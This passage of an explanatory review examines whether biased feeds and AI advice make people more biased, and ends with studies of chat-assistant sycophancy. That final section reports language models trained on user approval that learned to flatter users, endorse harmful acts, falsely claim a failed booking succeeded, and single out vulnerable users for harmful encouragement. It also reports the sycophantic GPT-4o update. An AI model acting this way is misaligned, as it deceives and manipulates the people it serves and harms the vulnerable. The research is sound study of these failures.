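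Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see how Facebook's algorithms worked and that the comparison doesn't cleanly isolate automatic behaviour. Without the training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether quick reactions caused News Feed's slant.

They also found what looks like a double penalty on Facebook for posts from outside a user's own group. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in News Feed, and 59.9% of the ten that a smaller group of about 100 users had most recently reacted to or commented on. But these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. There, 60% of all posts by people came from the user's own group, as did about 63% of those in the top ten. The lower percentages may include posts by companies in the total. If so, the rise to 59.9% might only mean that users respond more to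 people than to companies.

### Anger and hostility on Twitter

A feed can be full of angry posts because its algorithm exploits people's impulses or because people choose to follow angry accounts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the posts in random order. The researchers had registered their main hypotheses and analysis in advance.

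The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the user's political out-group. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked post would be angrier than a random chronological one 63% of the time, and more hostile to the out-group 57% of the time. Users also said the ranked posts made them feel worse about the out-group, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

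Milli and colleagues point out that the ranking might find the angry posts people would have picked for themselves, so they asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it. Users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm had selected, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that ranking increased the time people spent on the site. This fits the second view well, since the ranking held people's attention without giving them more of the political content they said they wanted.

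The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking formula, because the ranked feed also included posts from accounts the user didn't follow. The study also measured users' immediate feelings about individual posts, and those feelings may not have lasted.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the collected posts that the user said they valued most. They hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The new feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility toward the out-group, but possibly more content that users already agreed with.

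An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a feed has room for two of these four political posts:

| Post | Chance of engagement | User's rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post from the user's side | 3% | 6 |
| Furious post from the user's side | 6% | 4 |
| Calm post from the other side | 2% | 3 |
| Furious post from the other side | 5% | 1 |

Ranking by engagement shows the two furious posts, one from each side. Ranking by the user's ratings replaces the other side's furious post with a calm one from the user's own side, so the user sees only their own side. The user may not lose much, because a furious post from the other side is unlikely to help anyone understand that side. The calm post from the other side might help, but neither ranking shows it.

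Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement with stated preferences. In this example, adding the two numbers would again select both posts from the user's side. A platform that wanted to show people reasonable opponents would need a separate rule.

Agan and colleagues suggest using stated preferences to correct an engagement ranking instead of replacing it. A platform would survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of posts get more or fewer clicks than users' stated preferences would justify, and adjust the scores of similar posts. The platform wouldn't need to decide in advance which groups might face prejudice.

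They also propose a method that compares quick and slow behaviour. Suppose people are 6 percentage points less likely to finish watching an out-group member's video than an equally good one from their own group, but only 4 points less likely to comment on it. If a survey measures automaticity as 0.8 for watching and 0.4 for commenting, a straight line through these values gives a gap of 2 points at zero automaticity, which would be people's considered preference. The platform could then rank the video as if the gap were 2 points. This assumes that slower behaviour is less biased, which may not be true of angry comments. Like ranking by stated preferences, it also doesn't correct for prejudice that people endorse on reflection.

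### A feed that reduces the influence of extreme users

William Brady and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the Facebook audits by building the algorithms themselves. Their experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to frequent posters, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured posts likely to encourage constructive discussion.

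Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and almost 80% more common after it. These figures mostly describe what the researchers' own formula selected from Bluesky, so the effects on users are more informative. People with the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people with the chronological feed did. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. This underestimate is a bias in the strict sense, because the researchers could compare people's beliefs about others with what those others thought.

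But the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Brady concludes that over two months, ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do. X's ranked feed raised engagement in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, so this feed may not have closely resembled a commercial one.

The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate idea of what others found appropriate. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The experiment can't show which of the three changes to the ranking was responsible. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the effects might differ elsewhere. But the results suggest that a platform can make a feed less hostile without making it less enjoyable.

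### From slanted feeds to more biased people

The Facebook audits and the first two film experiments measured only rankings and the choices behind them, not whether using a ranked feed made anyone more biased. Milli and colleagues measured people's immediate feelings, and the Bluesky experiment measured people's beliefs about others.

The X experiments described in the previous section measured both political opinions and affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift towards conservative opinions, which would reinforce a bias only in people who already leaned that way. Affective polarisation is much closer to bias against an out-group. It changed when researchers moved hostile posts up or down, but Gauthier and colleagues detected no change when they switched on X's own ranking.

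Milli and colleagues found that engagement ranking favours hostile posts, so it might increase polarisation. But the researchers who deliberately moved hostile posts may have changed people's exposure to them more than engagement ranking does, so the effect of ranking could be smaller than the one they found.

### Testing both steps

A platform could test whether users' haste causes the ranking to favor own-group posts by training the same model twice on the same users and posts, once on quick signals, such as lingering on a post, and once on the same number of slower ones, such as saving an article after reading it. If only the model trained on quick signals ranked own-group posts above out-group posts that users wanted equally, that would be much better evidence than a comparison between News Feed and friend suggestions.

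The platform could then randomly assign users to one of these two feeds or a chronological one for six months. Before and after, each user would choose between two posts on the same subject, one hostile to the out-group and one neutral, shown in random order. They would make 20 of these choices under time pressure and 20 without it.

If people start by picking the hostile post 60% of the time and any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, each group would need about 1,150 people for a difference of two percentage points between feeds to be twice its standard error. A study of this size is practical without a platform's help, since researchers have already used a browser extension to rerank feeds on three platforms for six months in an experiment with 9,386 people.

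If people picked the hostile post more often only when rushed, the feed would have strengthened a reflex. If they also picked it more often when they had time to think, the feed would have changed their considered preferences. If the feeds differed but people's choices didn't, the ranking would have been biased without making people more biased.

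## Does advice from a biased AI change people's own judgements?

Researchers can test whether biased output makes people more biased more easily by studying AI advice than by studying feeds. They can compare the advice with the correct answer, and they can take the AI away to see how people judge without it.

People can follow bad advice without their own judgement changing. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from a computer may diagnose the next patient as well as before. The advice has changed the doctor's judgement only if the doctor makes the same kind of error in new cases, before seeing the computer's answer or with the computer off. Most experiments on AI advice measure only whether people follow it, but two sets of experiments also measured the judgements people then made on their own.

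### A network that learned people's slant

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second per array and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The figure fell from 57% in the first block of trials to 52% afterwards, so people were partly correcting themselves.

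The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half sad and half happy. It classified 65% of them as "more sad". It was correct on 66% of the arrays, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it was trained on. These figures imply that it classified roughly 81% of the sad arrays correctly, but only 51% of the happy ones.

Another 50 people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them "more sad". For each of the next 300 arrays, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs 33% of the time.

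People's first answers matter more because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that array. On average, 56.3% of these answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. People can't have been copying the network's answer, so they must have picked up its bias from earlier arrays.

They also became slightly more predictable by one crude measure. Always guessing "more sad" would have correctly predicted about half of their answers at the start and 61% by the end. The network was trained only to imitate the first group, so it was not rewarded for causing this change.

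For comparison, the researchers ran the same sequence with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers, then judged new arrays and called 54.8% of them "more sad", not significantly different from 53%. A third group saw the second group's answers, and its own first answers hardly changed.

The network's answers were more slanted than people's, but participants also knew that the answers came from an AI. To separate the effect of the slant from that of the label, Glickman and Sharot ran two more versions, each with 50 participants, that mislabelled the source of the answers.

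| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | Rise in "more sad" first answers, in points | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 6.4 | 33% |
| The network's | A person's | 3.9 | 17% |
| People's | An AI's | 2.5 | 32% |
| People's | A person's | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

People's decisions to change an answer on the spot depended mostly on whether the answers they saw were labelled as an AI's. When they thought an AI had produced other people's answers, they gave way to them almost as often as to the network's. The slant in their first answers depended more on whose answers they really saw, although the label also had a growing effect over time. Deferring to an AI and learning from it therefore seem to be partly separate. Glickman and Sharot suggest that an AI's slant is easier to learn because its answers are more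 consistent than people's.

Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but their experiment went round it only once. Testing whether the slant keeps growing would require training a second network on the third group's answers. The third group ended up more slanted than the people who supplied the training data, but less slanted than the network. The trials didn't show participants the correct answers, so the network's answers were their main evidence of how well they were doing. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI is rational for someone who believes it is better at the task.

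### Why noise amplifies bias

People answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and the network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. Glickman and Sharot suspected that noise in people's answers caused this increase, so they retrained the network on labels with different amounts of noise.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Slant in the labels | Slant in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
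| Accurate | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Accurate, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

With random labels, the faces contain no information about the answer, so a model does best by always giving the more common answer, which here is right 53% of the time. If it gave the two answers at random in the proportions 53 to 47, it would be right only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of the time. The network therefore called every array "more sad".

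People's real answers fall between these extremes. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of array, and two groups of judges who both say "more sad" 53% of the time overall. This table gives invented figures for how often each group says it for each kind.

| Kind of array | Careful judges | Hasty judges |
|---|---|---|
| Very sad | 98% | 58% |
| Slightly sad | 83% | 55% |
| Slightly happy | 23% | 51% |
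| Very happy | 8% | 48% |
| Average | 53% | 53% |
| Model that gives the likelier answer for each kind | 50% | 75% |

The hasty judges' answers are all close to 50%, so a slant of 3 points makes "sad" the likelier answer even for slightly happy arrays. The model then calls all of those arrays sad, although the judges were almost evenly split on them. The careful judges' answers are far enough from 50% that the same slant doesn't change which answer is likelier.

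### From face labels to clicks

The amplification in this example comes from turning a probability into a single answer. A model that reported a 51% chance of "more sad" for the slightly happy arrays would reproduce the judges' bias without amplifying it. Clicks are noisy too, but recommenders usually estimate probabilities, so training them on clicks needn't amplify bias by itself.

Ranking can still amplify a slant, as in the earlier example of hostile and neutral posts, but how much depends on what other information the recommender has. Suppose people click on hostile posts 1.06% of the time and on neutral posts 1.00%. A recommender with no other information puts every hostile post first. If it can also predict how much each post will appeal to the viewer for other reasons, and those reasons change the click rate by amounts spread evenly over a range of one percentage point, a hostile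 post outranks a neutral one only 56% of the time.

So noise in click data matters most when a recommender has little information about individual posts or viewers and has to rely on a broad category, such as the author's race or party. Large platforms have much more information than that, and far more than 5,000 answers to learn from. The extra answers help them estimate small probabilities accurately, but more data doesn't make a person's choices less erratic. We therefore can't use the 15-point slant in the face experiment to estimate the slant in a real feed.

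### Moving dots and pictures of managers

Glickman and Sharot next tested whether people would pick up a bias they didn't already have. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were going from left to right. Each person worked with three simple algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One always gave the right answer, one answered 25 percentage points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. People saw the algorithm's answer only after they had given their own and decided how much weight the algorithm's should have.

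When people used the biased algorithm, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 points before they used any algorithm, so they had taken on about 2 points of its 25-point error. Another 50 people used only the biased algorithm. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew over the five blocks.

The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a separate group that used only this algorithm. People therefore learn from good advice much as they do from bad advice, and a system that is right more often than its users could make them less biased.

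Participants misjudged how much the algorithms had influenced them. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, and rated the biased one about as influential as the erratic one, which hadn't made them biased. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the accurate and biased algorithms were equally influential. That result depends on how one compares a fall in error with a rise in bias, but participants clearly underestimated the biased algorithm's influence.

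The last experiment is the most like using a feed, because people saw pictures and received no advice. Glickman and Sharot prompted Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, for photographs of a financial manager. White men appeared in 85% of the results, although men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. Fifty people looked at these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they repeatedly chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from a group of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups.

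The share of choices that went to the white man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group of 50 people who looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28% to 27%. The difference between the two changes was significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 13 points. But participants knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, and some may have treated them as information about the job or guessed what the researchers expected. They answered immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether any change in how they thought about financial managers would have lasted a week.

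### Errors that outlast the AI

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people kept making a biased AI's errors after they stopped receiving its advice. Participants classified images of imaginary tissue samples containing dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample with more dark cells was positive for a fictitious disease and one with more light cells was negative. The rest used the opposite rule. Everyone practised first, and people working without the AI made few mistakes.

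The "AI" was a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each image. It was wrong on every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right on all the others. Participants could see the cells and knew the rule, so they could have caught every error.

In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples of this kind, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

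| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people made about half as many of these errors once the AI was gone, but more than three times as many as people who had never used it. In the third, they made almost as many as they had with the AI. The AI also influenced how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of five of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet.

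Individual results varied widely around the averages. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the AI group's errors was 3.2, well above the mean of 2.2, which is consistent with many people making few errors and some making a lot.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped examining the samples closely while the AI was helping, and then taken time to start again. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, for example that a sample is negative only if a large majority of its cells are light. The second explanation fits the third experiment better, because errors barely fell across 40 unaided trials. It also fits the errors on the evenly split samples, since carelessness alone wouldn't push people in one direction.

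These participants were not doctors, and an error in the experiment harmed nobody. Someone who believes the AI has information they lack may also treat its repeated answer as a correction to the rule.

### Hiring decisions

Biased recommendations can have a very large effect on people's hiring decisions while people can see the recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four of the candidates were qualified and had similarly good résumés. Two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was unqualified, so anyone who chose only qualified candidates had to pick more from one racial group than the other.

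The table gives the estimated chance that a participant favoured the white candidates for a high-status job, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

| AI's recommendations | Chance of favouring white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white and one non-white candidate | 49% |
| Usually white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Usually non-white candidates | 25% |
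| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias towards white candidates on their tests of three real language models. The AI in that condition favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants reproduced this bias almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the bias was total. An AI that recommended only non-white candidates swayed even participants who rated the recommendations as poor.

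The design made the recommendations unusually influential because the four candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. A recruiter who could see that one candidate was much better might not have followed the AI's recommendation. Few participants were likely to have a professional recruiter's experience, and the researchers discarded 15% of the trials because participants chose the unqualified candidate. The round without AI always came first, so the study can't show whether the AI's preferences still influenced people's choices after they stopped using it.

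Records from working recruiters suggest the opposite. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs handled over 27 months by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there see a list of recommended candidates for each job and can look through it or go straight to searching the database. The researchers divided the share of available women selected by the share of available men selected, so a ratio of 1 means women and men were selected at the same rate.

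| How candidates were selected | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| Top of the recommended list, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiter skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter looked at the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list made less slanted searches afterwards than those who skipped it. If they had absorbed the list's slant, their searches should have been more slanted. Kaya and Bogers take this as evidence that recruiters corrected the system.

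But recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the ratio. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters, which makes it hard to learn a preference for men from the list. Wilson and colleagues' participants could see each candidate's name and membership of ethnic organisations. The two studies are compatible if people pick up a bias more easily when they can see which group each candidate belongs to.

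### Medical decisions

Wrong advice also misleads doctors, even though they know more about their task than the participants in most of these experiments. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 paper *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

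Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 doctors and other clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. For the conditions the AI got wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time after seeing its prediction.

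How much harm this does depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, it was wrong 30% of the time, which puts the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy at about 71%. If it had been wrong 3% of the time and they had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have been about 81%. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were more accurate with AI assistance, and did worse with it in only 0.6% of observations. But people might check a more reliable AI's answers less. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people made errors more often as they got used to the AI.

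AI advice can also reinforce a mistake a doctor has already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a study of pathologists who estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate repeated a pathologist's own error, the pathologist became more attached to that error. Time pressure weakened this effect, which is surprising if haste makes people rely more on an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make their consequences worse.

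These studies show how readily doctors follow advice, which is a precondition for learning from it. None of them shows that doctors kept making the AI's errors when they later worked without it.

### When people ignore good advice

People also discount advice from algorithms. Glickman and Sharot cite one paper showing that people prefer algorithmic judgement and another showing that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In their own face experiment, participants kept their answer in two thirds of the cases where the network disagreed. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI.

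The same people can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology across 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

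Physicians rejected the AI's advice in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were at first wrong and the AI was right. They gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were at first right and the AI was wrong. In this study, ignoring good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than following bad advice. A warning that made physicians more suspicious of all of the AI's advice could have lowered their accuracy.

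*AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in one randomised trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

### Safeguards

In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI was sometimes wrong, but many still relied on it. Practicing alone first didn't help, since participants who did 40 trials before getting the AI then made as many errors as those who had it from the start.

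Showing people the AI's evidence can help or harm their judgement. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted 77% of the AI's useful corrections when they thought at least one citation supported its answer, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when the AI was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if they saw support, compared with 92% if they didn't. This second comparison covers just 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. *AI Consilium* summarises an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations didn't remove the effect of biased advice.

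Jabbour and colleagues' newer experiment tested a system that hid its doubtful predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that needed treatment. They seem to have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though the researchers had told them it wasn't. The test also favoured the system, because the researchers used the true diagnoses, which a real system wouldn't have, to hide every wrong prediction.

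Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés. These tests measure how quickly people link, for example, a racial group with high status, and companies use them in unconscious bias training. Taking the test seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant.

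The most reliable safeguard in these experiments was a more accurate AI. Glickman and Sharot also suggest warning people that an AI may bias them, though they say this still needs testing. Such warnings might work, because people who were falsely told that the network's answers came from a person picked up less of its bias.

### How long the effects last, and how to find out

Vicente and Matute had people use the AI and then tested them in the same session. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long the effect lasts. An error that persists for 40 trials might be gone the next morning, or might return whenever the person does the same task.

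A follow-up to test how long the slant lasts could be fairly small. In the face experiment, the standard error of 1.1 points for 50 people implies that individuals' shares of "more sad" answers had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If a slant of 2 points remained after a month, researchers would need about 120 people who had used the network and 120 who hadn't for the difference between the groups to be twice its standard error. They could test people after a day, a week and a month, and occasionally show some of them the correct answers, as often happens in real jobs. They could also train a new network on the participants' later answers to see whether the slant grows when the process is repeated.

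A feed selects items but doesn't usually include judgements about them, apart from displays such as predicted ratings. If people picked up the network's bias only when they saw its answers, we would learn little about feeds from these experiments. To test whether the results apply to recommenders, researchers could show another group only faces that the network had selected, without its answers.

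To test this in professionals, hospitals could each introduce a diagnostic AI on a randomly chosen date. Every few months, doctors would diagnose old cases with known outcomes while the AI was off. Nobody would have to give patients deliberately bad advice, because researchers could look for whatever systematic errors the AI had. If doctors who had used it began making those errors more often than doctors at hospitals still waiting for it, the AI would have changed their own judgement.

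## Do chat assistants trained on users' approval reinforce what users already think?

The network in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment showed everyone the same bias, but a chat assistant such as ChatGPT can slant its answers towards what each user already thinks. This is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

An assistant trained on its users' approval is much like a feed, because the person who receives the output also scores it. ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used those ratings as a reward in training. But an assistant writes its answers instead of choosing from existing posts, so it can always agree with the user, even on an opinion nobody else holds. It also rarely has to infer what the user thinks, because people often say so in the question.

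Someone who presses the thumbs-up button has usually read the answer and judged it, so the rating is closer to a stated preference than a click or time spent is. Lerman's argument that platforms mostly record reflexes therefore applies less to these ratings. But people rate answers almost immediately. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can rate the answer long before finding out whether the advice was good, and may approve of it because agreement is pleasant.

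### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, they trained the model to give more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated, then collected new conversations.

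| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user going ahead and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
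| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy and politics conversations, the model exploits what users already want, which fits the second view. The conversations about trying something harmful are closer to Russell's argument, because the model changes what the user does and then gets better ratings from a happier user. Williams and colleagues call that part of the setup unrealistic. They also trained the model on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model was not significantly more harmful than when trained on one or two steps.

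The researchers then made the simulated therapy users more realistic, so that only 2% of them rewarded encouragement to do something harmful and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful acts by the 2% and behave properly with everyone else. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model learned the same behavior when the descriptions left this out.

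A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose most users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable 2% only | 80.2% |

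Singling out vulnerable users increases the model's reward, however few of them there are, as long as the model can recognise them. With these numbers, the policy would reduce its reward if the model misclassified more than about 1.7% of the other users as vulnerable. Real users may be harder to tell apart.

Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, which worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little for the therapy model, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on standard tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of travelling. When only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic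 language. Such tests average over ordinary questions, so they miss behaviour that appears only with a few users.

The researchers simulated the users and decided what they would reward. Like the simulated recommenders, these models show that training will produce systems that exploit people if the ratings allow it, but not how often real ratings do.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI came close to running this experiment on real users by accident when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,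 which took about a day.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI reported no test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so we don't know how much of the flattery came from them.

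Users' approval also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their "usage patterns". Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. Approval therefore counted both as a reward in training and in the decision to launch, which works like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied.

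An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with answers that people like at first and regret later. But rewarding long-term satisfaction could also create an incentive to make people easier to satisfy, which is what worries Russell.

### How strongly approval favours agreement

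Researchers disagree about how much human ratings cause sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for sycophancy in three public datasets in which people chose between answers, using a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user.

In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that used paid raters. They did so 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare models, and 52% in Community Alignment, which drew on raters in five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak and say it appears mostly where agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right.

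A weak preference can still have a strong effect in training, as it can in ranking. If two answers are equally good in other ways and the agreeable one usually wins, the model gets more reward by always agreeing. In the researchers' breakdown, the preference for agreement was largest when Chatbot Arena users made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter. The more agreeable answer then won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won on such claims. People rating answers to their own questions are the most like ChatGPT's users, so the Chatbot Arena result is probably the better guide to thumbs ratings.

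Sycophancy may also have causes other than users' ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes work by Perez and colleagues that found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, though a later test on OpenAI's models didn't reproduce the result. Training a model to sound warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), this training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief.

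Giving an assistant information about its user has a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did. Removing the thumbs ratings might therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy in an assistant that remembers its users.

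### Advice about quarrels

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually give only their own side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what the user had done (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). Averaged over the paper's three sets of questions, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points and would put it at about 87%. These rates count only answers that took a clear position, which for a typical model were just 885 of 3,027. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

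The third set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which readers had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Because the posts were chosen so that the human rate would be zero, any disagreement with Reddit makes a model look too lenient. A better test is to describe the same conflict from each side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that in earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts, which honest disagreement with Reddit can't explain.

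Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either an endorsing or a critical AI. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the endorsing AI than with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

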